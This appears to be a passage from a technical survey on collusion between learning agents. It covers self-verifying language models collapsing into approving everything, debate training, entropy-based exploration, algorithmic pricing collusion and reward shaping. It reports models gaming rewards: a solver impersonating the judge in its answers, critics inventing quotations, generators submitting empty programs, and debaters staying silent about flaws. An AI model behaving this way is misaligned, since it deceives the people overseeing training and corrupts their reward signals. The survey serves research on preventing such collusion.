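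A poor verifier is not enough to cause the collapse. When Dash and colleagues used the initial model as a verifier without training it further, the score was almost unchanged after 200 steps, at 73.8%. They also used two larger models as fixed verifiers. In a separate check, these models wrongly approved 28% and 29% of the checklist items that an answer had failed, yet training against them raised the IFEval score to 84.2% and 85.0% after 500 steps. A fixed verifier that makes many mistakes can still rank good answers above bad ones on average, but training that makes the verifier more permissive removes that ranking.

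To stabilise the shared model, the team made three changes:

- The verifier judged each item several times, which made the reward less noisy.
- The model also trained as a verifier, on examples with known labels and on its own recent answers. It labelled the recent answers itself, but only where its repeated judgements mostly agreed.
- A penalty lowered the rate of yes answers on responses that had failed the checklist as a whole.

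With labelled examples, three judgements per item and a strong penalty, the score reached 74.8%. A weaker penalty gave 75.6%, adding the model's own recent answers gave 76.3%, and eight judgements per item gave 77.0%. These gains are modest compared with those from a separate verifier. The stabilised runs lasted only 100 steps, so they do not show that the safeguards would still work after 400. Two of the three changes depend on the model's own judgements, and only the labelled examples add outside information. The labelled examples are therefore the most important safeguard if the verifier has already become too lenient, because it would then keep answering yes when its judgements were repeated.

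### Rewards that make grading too easy

A grader can also collect reward without becoming lenient. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained one model both to write programs and to compare pairs of them. The generator earned 1 if its program passed every test and 0 otherwise. The verifier gave each program in a pair a score $v$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and earned more the closer its scores were to the truth $y$, which was 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one:

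$$r = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in \{A,B\}} \mathbb{1}\big(|v_i - y_i| \le 0.2\big)\,\big(1 - |v_i - y_i|\big)$$

The first factor in the sum is a threshold. A score more than 0.2 away from the truth earns nothing.

Singh and colleagues added the threshold to prevent what they call the safe bet collapse, in which the verifier gives every program a score near 0.5. They say this happens because a middling score avoids being badly wrong, but the expected reward suggests a slightly different explanation. Without the threshold, a score of $v$ for a program that is correct with probability $c$ earns $cv + (1-c)(1-v)$ on average. If the verifier cannot tell good programs from bad and sees equal numbers of each, this average is 0.5 whatever the score, so the reward gives no incentive to move away from 0.5. With the threshold, a score of 0.5 earns nothing, while a confident guess earns 0.5 on average.

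In the second collapse, the empty solution loop, the generator submits empty or obviously wrong programs, and the verifier earns a high reward for marking them as wrong, which is easy and correct. An empty program earns zero on the tests, but so does every other attempt at a problem the model never solves, so the generator loses no reward by submitting one. Singh and colleagues therefore trained the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program.

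As a side effect of this rule, at least half the programs the verifier sees are correct, so approving everything would earn it at least 0.5 on average. A verifier that can distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones earns close to 1, so learning to do this still increases its reward.

With both rules in place, the jointly trained model solved more problems on the first attempt than a model trained only to write programs. The improvement was 2.9 and 2.7 percentage points on two versions of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, and 8.7 points on another programming benchmark, CodeContests. Singh and colleagues used both rules throughout their main comparisons, so the results do not show how much each rule contributed. The tests probably account for much of the improvement, because they tied the generator's reward to something neither role could change.

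### Whether this counts as collusion

Singh and colleagues write that the generator and verifier "collude to maximize reward", though both are roles within one model, with one set of weights and a combined training objective. Calling their behaviour collusion is an interpretation. It partly fits the definition used here, because the measured reward rises at the expense of the person overseeing training, but there are no separate agents that could each deviate from an agreement. One could equally describe the model as a single agent that has learned to tamper with its own reward.

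The choice of description affects which remedies look promising. Breaking up an agreement between two agents might require a new partner or a reward for defecting. In always-yes collapse, a developer can replace the model's grading with a fixed verifier, as Dash and colleagues did in their more successful runs.

A reward can also go flat when no grader is being trained. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain the decisions of access policies, which are programs that allow or block an action. Each policy had only 124,416 possible inputs, so the researchers could compute exactly which features determined each decision. This let them measure how faithful every explanation was while they trained the model on a cruder reward.

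One crude reward checked only whether the explanation named the right decision, allow or block. Nearly every explanation did, so the reward quickly reached 1.0. In 137 of the 150 training steps, the explanations sampled together earned equal rewards, so the model received no signal. Faithfulness went from 0.731 to 0.714, a change within the measurement error. Two runs that started from the same model but used the exact measure as the reward reached 0.838 and 0.905.

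The grader was a fixed program that could not become more lenient, so there was no collusion here. The reward was flat because the grader's score never depended on the quality of the reasons. The figure of 137 comes from a single run, but when Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, the model still received no signal in 113 of 150 steps. When they trained with a fixed language model as the grader, the run ended at 0.865, about as good as the exact reward, so using a language model as the grader does not by itself flatten the reward.

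A reward stuck at its maximum is therefore poor evidence of collusion. A developer could distinguish the two cases by keeping a set of answers known to be bad and having the grader reassess them at intervals during training. The approval rate for these answers would rise in always-yes collapse but stay the same with a fixed grader that checks the wrong thing.

### Debate and opposed rewards

Debate is a training method designed to reward models for exposing flaws. Two models, or one model in two roles, argue in front of a judge, and each earns reward for winning. Researchers hope it will let a person or a weaker model supervise a stronger one, because the judge no longer has to find every flaw alone.

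In the simplest version, a solver answers a question, a critic attacks the answer and a judge decides whether to accept it. If the solver earns $r$, the critic earns $1-r$, so they cannot increase their total reward by colluding. A critic that lets a bad answer pass loses whatever reward the solver gains. If an objection would change the judge's decision, a silent critic could earn more by objecting.

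If the critic concedes every time and the judge accepts every answer, the critic always earns 0 and the solver always earns 1, so neither gets a training signal. Opposed rewards rule out this collusion as a strict equilibrium, but the pair can stay in it if the critic never tries contesting an answer.

If both sides of a debate propose the same answer, neither can win, and they may learn nothing from the round. Matching answers are especially likely when both debaters are copies of one network, and the copies can agree on a wrong answer as easily as on a right one. A designer could resample until the answers differ, but that takes a lot of compute if the network nearly always gives the same answer. Having one side answer and the other attack that answer avoids the tie, but the critic may still concede.

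Penalising both debaters when the judge cannot decide may discourage fruitless arguments, but it also gives them a shared interest in not confusing the judge, so they may leave flaws unmentioned. Suppose a win earns 1 and a loss 0, and a critic has found a real flaw that is hard to explain. If it says nothing, it wins 30% of the time. If it explains the flaw, it wins 40% of the time, loses 40% and leaves the judge undecided in the remaining 20%.

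| Reward to each side if the judge is undecided | Critic stays silent | Critic explains the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

With the penalty, the critic gets a higher reward by staying silent, and its silence raises the solver's reward from 0.20 to 0.70. Both would gain, while the person who relies on the judge would be worse off. Giving both an extra reward for agreeing on an answer would create the same kind of incentive, since the judge cannot always verify the answer.

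### How a developer might rule out collusion

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) examines what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The paper's safety case requires training to reach an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy.

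They propose to argue first that training has reached a local equilibrium, citing diminishing returns from further training. Diminishing returns are weak evidence for anything stronger than a local equilibrium, since returns also diminish when the debaters never try a profitable deviation. They therefore also want "exploration guarantees", which are evidence that the debaters are not missing out on much higher reward from strategies they have not explored.

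Such a guarantee would also be evidence against collusion between the debaters. A debater that deliberately ignores a flaw gives up the reward for pointing it out. If a developer could show that no unexplored strategy would earn much more, such silence would be unlikely. One of their ideas is to hold one debater's policy fixed and keep training its opponent. If the first debater's reward hardly falls, the opponent probably had no reply that was much better. This is the same best-response test described for language models, and it carries the same risk that the extra training gets stuck.

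The argument depends on a judge that rewards valid objections. If the judge ignores them, a debater loses no reward by staying silent, and even a perfect exploration guarantee would not reveal the problem. Buhl and colleagues also consider a model that stands in for human judges and might misrepresent their views, perhaps by colluding with the debaters. They suggest testing whether that model can deceive in this way. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to obtain robust exploration guarantees, which is the largest gap in the argument. They also have no good evidence that training will avoid getting stuck in a local optimum.

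### What happened when Google DeepMind trained debaters

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) provides the most substantial training evidence so far. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The same network played solver and critic, and a weaker, fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged them. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and $r$ was the share of votes for the solver. The researchers knew the right answers but, except in one comparison run, used them only to measure accuracy.

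| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the correct answers. The gain of two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after the peak. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 to 500 words. With a critic, accuracy held near its peak. But the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on solutions, so slower learning may explain part of the difference in how soon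 the solver began to exploit the judge.

The critic's behaviour is the best evidence that opposed rewards can break up easy agreement. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. In preliminary experiments that allowed draws, debate did no better than training without a critic, and neither did debate with a fixed model as the critic.

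One experiment came close to a direct test of collusion. The researchers prompted the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to convince the judge of the wrong verdict, so if both had complied, they would have worked together to get wrong answers accepted. With a weakened judge, training still raised accuracy to roughly the same peak as without these prompts, though the judge's verdicts were less reliable. Kenton and colleagues call prompted misalignment a relatively mild test. A prompt is probably much easier to override than a habit that earlier training has reinforced.

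Opposed rewards also gave the critic a new way to exploit the judge. When critiques could be any length, the critic won on almost every problem because of the judge's bias towards long text. A critic that always wins leaves the solver with almost no reward for any answer, right or wrong. The team had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding the limit. With the weakened judge, the critic still invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge's verdicts more accurate.

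### Why debate reached a plateau

Accuracy in debate training stopped improving about 40% of the way through, below the level that the correct answers made possible. To see whether the two roles were still learning, Kenton and colleagues matched each version of the solver and critic against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Later versions did better at first, but the advantage faded, and there was no clear cycle of each side countering the other. This is expected near a local equilibrium, but it does not establish whether a better critic existed.

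Two further experiments suggest that the judge was part of the problem. When the researchers rewarded the critic for correctly classifying solutions, it learned to do so accurately, so it could recognise errors. When they instead rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too stubborn or its votes too noisy. If a true objection and a false one are about equally persuasive, the critic gains little by finding the true one, and more exploration would not help much. But Kenton and colleagues do not have a full explanation for the plateau.

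*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton about their work of the same title, makes a limited claim about collusion. They write that already misaligned debaters "could easily collude in the debate to fool the judge". Their method starts with models that do not yet collude and trains them in a way that "locally precludes collusion". This seems to mean that if the critic becomes slightly less likely to report flaws, it loses reward, and training pushes it back toward reporting them.

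This claim covers preventing collusion, not ending collusion that already exists. If a pair of models never raises objections, training has no rewarded objections to reinforce, and a model could maintain this by deliberately not objecting. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore recommend training models on debate first and only later using debates between them to catch bad behaviour.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried the more elaborate form of debate that Buhl and colleagues had in mind. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses one to examine further, ideally the one where the estimator is most mistaken. This repeats until a claim is simple enough to check. In theory, honest play wins if the estimator responds as well as it can and small errors in its probabilities do not change the conclusion.

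The two roles started as separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, and debated questions about long reading passages. Guan and Hou report that the agents either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative behaviour. They conclude that gradient training may not be able to learn an equilibrium with the right incentives, and that scale alone does not explain the failure.

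The experiment is too small to support the second part of that conclusion. Training lasted at most 100 iterations and updated the prover's policy only once every five, so the prover had at most 20 updates. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability. Such a small model might fail simply because it cannot yet break down claims or follow the rules. The result is weak evidence that agents may not learn the intended equilibrium, and a longer run with a model that can already play the game would be a much better test.

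## Whether more exploration ends the collusion

If agents keep colluding because they never try a profitable deviation, more exploration may end the collusion, depending on how they explore. Exploration can mean several different interventions, and some of them hardly ever produce the profitable deviation. Exploration can also move agents from competition to collusion, or from a good joint outcome to a worse one.

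### Four ways to explore

- **Random actions:** with some small probability, the agent ignores its policy for one round and then goes back to it.
- **An entropy bonus:** the designer adds a weight *w* times the policy's entropy to the reward, which keeps the policy itself spread out. A policy that always charges one price has an entropy of 0, and one that picks evenly among 15 prices has an entropy of ln 15, or about 2.7.
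- **A restart:** the agent throws away its learned policy and trains again from a random one.
- **A sustained trial:** the agent follows a complete alternative policy for many rounds and compares the total reward with what the old policy earned.

Random actions are the easiest kind of exploration to add, but in the standard test market they mostly provide evidence against undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that a one-round price cut usually loses money even when a longer deviation would be profitable, because the agent then returns to its old policy and responds badly to the rival's own price cut.

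The longer deviation also requires the agent to change its next few prices, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Even if the agent picks a random price in 10% of rounds, it charges any particular run of five unfavoured prices only about once in 76 billion rounds. A Q-learner can learn the plan in pieces, because its update carries the value of a good reply back to the action before it. But it has to visit every situation along the plan often enough to learn the right price there, and the rival's policy has to stay roughly the same while it does.

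A sustained trial measures the whole plan, including the later rounds that make it profitable, but it is hard to choose which plan to try. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could compute the best one because they knew the rival's table, whereas a real seller would have to train a new policy against a rival that might change. Their calculation also covers only the first agent's reply. Prices might not fall to the competitive level once the rival adapted, and the best reply may itself involve high prices in some rounds.

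Restarts help when different starting points lead to different results. In the coordination game with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, 22% of starting points lead to the worse outcome, so three independent runs would all end there about 1% of the time. In the pricing market, every run already starts with random prices. The 1,024 pairs still averaged a price index of 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.18, so another restart would most likely produce another colluding pair.

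### What an entropy bonus does for one agent

A designer can calculate the gradient of an entropy bonus from the policy alone. The bonus therefore pushes towards a rare action even in batches where the agent never tries it. In the earlier two-action example, where the alternative earns *g* more than the habit and has probability *p*, the slope becomes

$$p(1-p)\left[g + w\ln\frac{1-p}{p}\right]$$

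With a gain of 0.2, a starting probability of 0.0001 and a weight of 0.05, the bracket starts at 0.66 instead of 0.2. The time to reach a probability of one half falls from about 50,000 units to about 16,500, which is still long because the factor $p(1-p)$ remains.

The bonus has more effect if it is there from the start. Suppose the habit looks better than the alternative by 0.2 for a while, perhaps because the partner is still learning. The same weight then keeps the alternative's probability at about 1.8%, whereas without the bonus it would keep falling towards zero.

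Mei and colleagues proved that, with an entropy bonus, exact gradient training of a single agent approaches its end point exponentially fast. Without the bonus, the shortfall cannot in general shrink faster than 1/*t*. However, the policy that training approaches with the bonus maximises reward plus bonus, so it still takes worse actions some of the time.

### A convergence theorem for several agents

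Agents that learn separately can get trapped even when each knows its exact gradient. Zhang and colleagues proved that a strong enough entropy bonus removes these traps for agents in a network that share a reward. The agents maximise

$$J_w = J + w\sum_i\sum_s \omega_i(s)\,h\big(\pi_i(\cdot|s)\big)$$

Here *J* is the average reward, *h* is the entropy of agent *i*'s policy in situation *s*, and $\omega_i(s)$ is a weight that the designer fixes in advance for that situation. The theorem requires

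$$w\,\omega_{\min} > \bar L$$

where $\omega_{\min}$ is the smallest of these weights and $\bar L$ limits how sharply the average reward can curve as the policies change. Entropy curves downwards everywhere, so enough of it turns a landscape with several peaks into one with a single peak. The expected gap between the agents' $J_w$ and the best possible $J_w$ then shrinks geometrically. It stops at an error that comes from imperfect value estimates, from the step sizes and from ignoring distant agents.

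There are further conditions:

- Each agent keeps the probability of every action above some floor δ throughout training. The guaranteed speed is proportional to δ², so a low floor makes it very slow.
- Every situation has a positive weight in the bonus.
- Whatever the policies, the agents keep reaching every situation, and the effect of where they started fades quickly.
- An agent's influence on others fades with distance in the network.

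The guarantee applies to reward plus bonus, so the agents may end up with less reward than they could have earned. Zhang and colleagues call the method "a remedy rather than a universal fix" because the bonus has to be strong. The theorem also assumes that the agents share a reward. If two sellers shared their profit, reliable convergence to their best joint policy would make customers worse off.

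### How strong the bonus must be in the coordination game

The coordination game is small enough to solve. The expected reward is $J(p,q) = 1 - p - q + 3pq$, where *p* and *q* are the agents' probabilities of choosing *a*. Adding *w* times each agent's entropy and setting the gradient to zero gives

$$3q-1 = w\ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad 3p-1 = w\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If *p* were larger than *q*, the first equation would have the smaller left side but the larger right side, which is impossible. So *p* and *q* must be equal at every stationary point, and both equations reduce to

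$$3p - 1 = w\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The table gives the solutions for several weights. The boundary applies to pairs that start with equal probabilities, and the last column leaves out the bonus.

| Weight *w* | Low end point | Boundary between basins | High end point | Reward at the high end point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.306 | above 0.9999 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.0075 | 0.265 | above 0.9999 | 2.00 |
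| 0.3 | 0.062 | 0.185 | 0.9987 | 1.99 |
| 0.33 | none | none | 0.9976 | 1.99 |
| 1 | none | none | 0.804 | 1.33 |

A weak bonus moves the trap only a little away from zero. As the weight grows, the low end point and the boundary approach each other, and at a weight of about 0.32 they meet near *p* = 0.12 and disappear. Just above that weight, every start leads to a probability of about 0.998. But the pair may take a long time to get there, because a plateau remains near *p* = 0.12. At a weight of 0.33, the gradient there is only about 0.02, compared with 0.5 at *p* = 0.5.

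Once both probabilities are above one third, the designer can remove the bonus, and the pair moves the rest of the way to *a* and earns 2. If the designer removes it while both are still below one third, the pair drifts back to *b*. If the bonus's weight never exceeds 0.32, a pair that starts in the trap stays there, however long the bonus lasts.

The threshold of 0.32 depends on this game's rewards. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 would raise it to 3.2. If each agent received −1 instead of 0 for a mismatch, it would rise to about 0.73. A proof that needs the objective to curve downwards everywhere, like that of Zhang and colleagues, requires a weight of at least 0.75 in this game, which is more than the 0.32 needed. At a weight of 0.75, the pair earns only 1.66 until the bonus is removed.

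*DICE* (2026), which applies entropy bonuses to coordination between language models, proves that these bonuses give each agent exactly one best reply to the others. This alone does not make the joint outcome unique. In the coordination game with an entropy weight of 0.2, each agent has one best reply to any partner policy, but the table still contains three pairs of policies that are best replies to each other.

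### Which outcome exploration selects

A strong bonus leads to the better outcome in this game but to the worse one in others. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) analyses what happens when agents using a smooth version of Q-learning raise exploration and then lower it again. The resting points of this learning process satisfy the same kind of equation as above. At high exploration there is only one resting point, where both agents choose almost at random. As exploration falls, the agents follow that point to one of the game's equilibria.

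If the agents agree on which equilibrium is better, they end up at the risk-dominant one. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium whose action earns more on average against a partner who plays each of the two actions half the time. In the coordination game, *a* earns 1 on average against such a partner and *b* earns 0.5, so exploration leads the agents to *a*.

A stag hunt shows the opposite effect. Two hunters earn 3 each if both go for the stag and 1.5 each if both go for hares. If only one goes for the stag, that hunter earns 0 and the other earns 2. Against a partner who chooses by coin toss, hunting the stag earns 1.5 on average and hunting hares earns 1.75. A pair that starts out hunting the stag will therefore switch to hares if exploration gets high enough, and they will keep hunting hares when exploration is lowered again. When both agents explore equally, the resting point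 near the stag disappears at an exploration weight of about 0.36. Enough exploration by one agent alone also removes it.

Leonardos and Piliouras proved that a period of exploration can raise or lower the agents' reward by an arbitrarily large factor, depending on the game. If the agents prefer different equilibria, the result also depends on when and how strongly each one explores.

Their analysis also suggests that exploration can help agents collude. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards of 3, 1, 5 and 0, suppose each agent chooses between two policies: always defect, or cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. At a discount factor of 0.9, the retaliating policy earns 30 against itself and 9 against constant defection. Always defecting earns 14 against the retaliator and 10 against itself. Against a partner equally likely to use either policy, retaliation averages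 19.5 and constant defection 12, so sustained trials of these two policies would favour collusion. Constant defection becomes risk-dominant only at discount factors below 0.6. Random errors in single rounds, however, undermine retaliation, as shown by the soft policies that lost their installed collusion.

*High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) proves that, in cooperative teams, a strong enough entropy bonus makes policy gradient agents converge to the same joint policy from any start. In a toy game and in a learning environment called Yokai, bonuses strong enough to do this produced extremely poor policies, even after the researchers removed the randomness from them. Convergence also depends on the form of the bonus. For the standard maximum-entropy objective, which counts entropy as part of the long-run return, the paper constructs a game with two incompatible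 end points at every bonus weight.

### Exploration in pricing experiments

Several studies attribute high prices to too little exploration. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated agents that buy and sell a storable good, with an application to batteries. The agents quickly reached outcomes that looked collusive, and Abada and Lambin argue that imperfect exploration could explain this without any sophisticated strategy. They also found that a regulator could improve outcomes with a suitable intervention while the agents were still learning. This finding offers a way to prevent collusion but does not establish that the same intervention would work on agents that had finished learning.

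*Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) proves a version of this for memoryless Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma. If exploration fades too fast after both agents have come to rank cooperation first, they never learn to compete. If exploration stays constant, they do not settle on cooperation. The second result seems to conflict with Banchio and Mantegazza's cycles, in which memoryless agents cooperate most of the time despite constant exploration. Abada and colleagues approximate average behaviour and add conditions on the learning rates, which may account for the difference. In their simulations of a market with one-round memory and final exploration rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, more thorough exploration lowered the rate of cooperation.

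In their 2023 work distinguishing genuine from spurious collusion, Calvano and colleagues tested whether exploration removes both. Two sellers offered identical products with a cost of 1, and customers would pay up to 2. One group of Q-learners explored at random. The other group started with unrealistically high estimates for every price, so it tried each price until its estimate fell. The researchers averaged the results of 1,000 runs for each setting.

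| Agents | High starting estimates | Random exploration |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Prices well above cost | Almost always about 1.07, the lowest price above cost |
| Memory, but little concern for future profit | High prices | Competitive prices |
| Memory and enough patience | High prices | Over 80% of monopoly profit |

Random exploration early in training therefore removed high prices where agents could not retaliate or had no reason to, but patient agents with memory still reached them. Calvano and colleagues interpret these remaining high prices as genuine collusion because the agents punished forced price cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's objections to that test apply here too.

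Exploration that never fades does not always prevent cooperation either. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, simulated a prisoner's dilemma with one-round memory for 200 million rounds at constant exploration rates. The agents keep switching between strategies, so Meylahn and Schäfer measured how much time they spend in each. They predict that Pavlov, the win-stay, lose-shift policy, is more stable than constant defection if the discount factor exceeds

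$$\delta_c = \frac{2(T+P-R-S)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,[\,2(R-P)+\varepsilon(P+S-R-T)\,]}$$

where ε is the exploration rate, *R* and *P* are the rewards for joint cooperation and joint defection, and *T* and *S* are the rewards for defecting alone and cooperating alone. With Banchio and Mantegazza's rewards of 3.6, 2, 3.8 and 1.8, the critical discount factor is 0.25 without exploration, 0.31 at a rate of 10% and 0.40 at 20%. More exploration makes cooperation harder to sustain, but fairly patient agents can still manage it.

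The formula is a heuristic that compares how easily each strategy's estimates could change order. Across 13,680 combinations of settings, with exploration rates from 10% to 20% and discount factors from 0.55 to 0.85, it scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on a measure of predictive accuracy. Always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5 on that measure. Bertrand and colleagues saw no cooperation at an exploration rate of 20% in their own simulations, so other settings matter too.

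More exploration can make collusion more common. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), one collusive pricing pattern appeared more often when patient agents explored for longer during training. It appeared in more than 70% of runs when the agents also updated their estimates slowly. Frick points out that agents cannot learn to collude while the rival prices completely at random, because such a rival never punishes anything. Both can be true if the agents use early exploration to fill in their tables and learn to collude later, as their rivals become more predictable.

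Even if permanent exploration stops agents from colluding, it can keep prices above the competitive level. Random choices from the standard market's 15 prices average halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, so sellers that otherwise compete but choose at random in 20% of rounds would have a price index of about 0.1. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* found this effect with memoryless agents, whose collusion index rose at high exploration rates although they had not learned to collude. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) notes that exploration is also costly for sellers when they judge their algorithms by the profit earned while learning.

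### Entropy collapse in language models

Language models trained by reward often lose their randomness early in training, which developers call entropy collapse. Training reinforces the answers that earn the most reward and makes the others rarer, so the model has fewer differences to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring. According to *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026), unless entropy is controlled, it limits the size of the policy's gradient. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links more severe collapse to worse calibration, so the model's confidence matches its accuracy less well.

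The training method affects the collapse. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why GRPO loses entropy while its variant DAPO implicitly preserves some. But entropy can still fall under DAPO. In *Internalize the Temperature* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO had a sharp early drop in entropy, which then stayed low, and the model's reward improved much more slowly towards the end.

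*Internalize the Temperature* then "reheated" the model, using self-distillation to spread out its probabilities before training continued. The reheated model reached a higher reward than ordinary DAPO. Reheating only the sampling, which made the model's answers more varied, also helped on nearly all benchmarks, but less. Methods that tried to preserve entropy throughout training gave small and inconsistent gains. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) reports better results from controlling entropy more exactly. Its method, Entrocraft, rejects some sampled answers so that entropy follows a curve the developer chooses.

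These results are good evidence that some plateaus occur because the model hasn't tried better answers. In Razin and colleagues' question-answering task, by contrast, neither higher sampling temperatures nor entropy bonuses helped. The reheated models could probably still produce better answers when they sampled more widely, while the models in that task almost never could. But each of these experiments trained a single model, with no partner to collude with.

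### When exploration has nothing to find

Restoring entropy cannot help a model whose grader approves everything, because the answers become more varied but all still earn full marks. A model might also deliberately avoid exploring, which would make it harder to obtain the exploration guarantees that Buhl and colleagues want for debate.

If retaliation makes every deviation unprofitable, exploration gives the agents accurate evidence that they should keep colluding. More exploration can still end the collusion by making the agents so erratic that retaliation no longer deters deviation, but this effect depends on the randomness, and the agents may return to collusion when it fades. Sellers in the standard test market start by choosing every price at random and learn to collude as exploration declines. A temporary burst of random pricing followed by the same decline would largely repeat the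 training that produced the collusion.

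## Whether different rewards end the collusion

If no agent can increase its reward by deviating, the designer has to change the rewards to end the collusion. Some changes can only steer agents towards an equilibrium that already exists. To remove a collusive equilibrium, the new rewards have to let at least one agent gain by deviating.

### Shaping that keeps the equilibria

Reward shaping means paying an agent an extra reward to guide its learning. In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and pays the agent

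$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from *s* to *s'*, where γ is the discount factor. Moving to a situation with a higher potential earns a bonus, but the agent pays it back later. Over an endless run the payments cancel, except for one term:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

This total depends only on where the agent starts, so shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, and a deviation gains or loses exactly as much as before. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, used this argument to prove that the Nash equilibria of a game stay the same however many agents receive such rewards. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) adds the converse, that any other kind of shaping reward changes the equilibria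 of at least some games.

If retaliation makes collusion an equilibrium, it will still be one after potential-based shaping. But competition is also an equilibrium, and shaping may affect which of the two the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko tested for this effect with two Q-learners in a coordination game. The first agent chooses between a safe branch worth 9 and a risky one, where the pair earns 10 if their actions match and −10 if they don't. Devlin and Kudenko ran each version of the experiment 100 times.

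| Extra reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | The outcome worth 10 in 72% of runs |
| Potential that favours matching | The outcome worth 10 in every run |
| Potential that favours mismatching | The safe outcome worth 9 |
| Fixed bonuses that favour mismatching | To mismatch |

The misleading potential kept the agents from reaching their best outcome, but it could not make them mismatch, because mismatching is not an equilibrium. The fixed bonuses could make them mismatch, because those bonuses were never deducted from the agents' later rewards.

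Shaping redirects Q-learners because, as Devlin and Kudenko proved, a shaped agent behaves as if the designer had added Φ(*s*) to all its starting estimates for situation *s*. In principle, shaping could also change the behaviour of Q-learners that have stopped exploring. Suppose two sellers always charge the same high price, and the designer gives that situation a potential of 1 and every other situation 0. At a discount factor of 0.95, each seller now loses 0.05 per round by staying, so its estimate for its usual price gradually falls by 1. Its estimates for other prices do not change, so any price that was less than 1 behind eventually ranks first and the seller tries it. The seller loses 1 as soon as it leaves, so it gains nothing overall from the shaping, but it has tested another price. Devlin and Kudenko did not try this on agents that had already stopped exploring.

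Potential-based shaping would help a policy gradient learner much less, because it adds the same constant to the return of every policy and so leaves the exact gradient unchanged. It might make the estimated gradient less noisy, but it cannot shorten the long waits that rare deviations cause even with exact gradients.

*Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) treats the choice of extra rewards as an optimisation problem for an outside designer. If the designer uses only potentials, they select among the existing equilibria. Other rewards also let the designer change which outcomes are equilibria.

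### A penalty for retaliation

Sivachandran and Paleja call their method for discouraging retaliation CURB. It has two parts: a penalty and made-up experience.

The penalty depends on how differently an agent prices after its rival has defected and after its rival has cooperated. They measure this with the total variation distance:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\,\pi(a \mid \text{rival defected}) - \pi(a \mid \text{rival cooperated})\,\big|$$

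*D* is 0 if the agent prices the same way in both cases and 1 if it never uses the same price in both. The agent's reward in each round is its profit minus λ*D*, where λ is the weight of the penalty. In the pricing experiments, any price below the rival's recent median counted as a defection, and the program estimated *D* from the last 500 rounds. Sellers that always charge the competitive price have a *D* of 0, so they incur no penalty.

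For retaliation to deter undercutting, the rival's behaviour has to change by at least a certain amount. Let *R* be the payoff range, meaning the highest possible reward in a round minus the lowest, and let Δ be the discounted future reward that retaliation takes away. Sivachandran and Paleja prove that *D* is then at least

$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\Delta}{R}$$

Their main theorem says that if the penalty weight satisfies

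$$\lambda > \frac{R}{\varepsilon^* - 2\alpha}$$

then any penal code at which the learning settles contains no punishment. Here α is the largest error rate of the rule that detects defections.

With a discount factor of 0.95, a loss of twice the payoff range and a perfect detector, the minimum difference is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, so the guarantee requires a penalty weight above ten payoff ranges. If the detector is wrong 2% of the time, the threshold rises to about 17 payoff ranges, and at 5% there is no guarantee.

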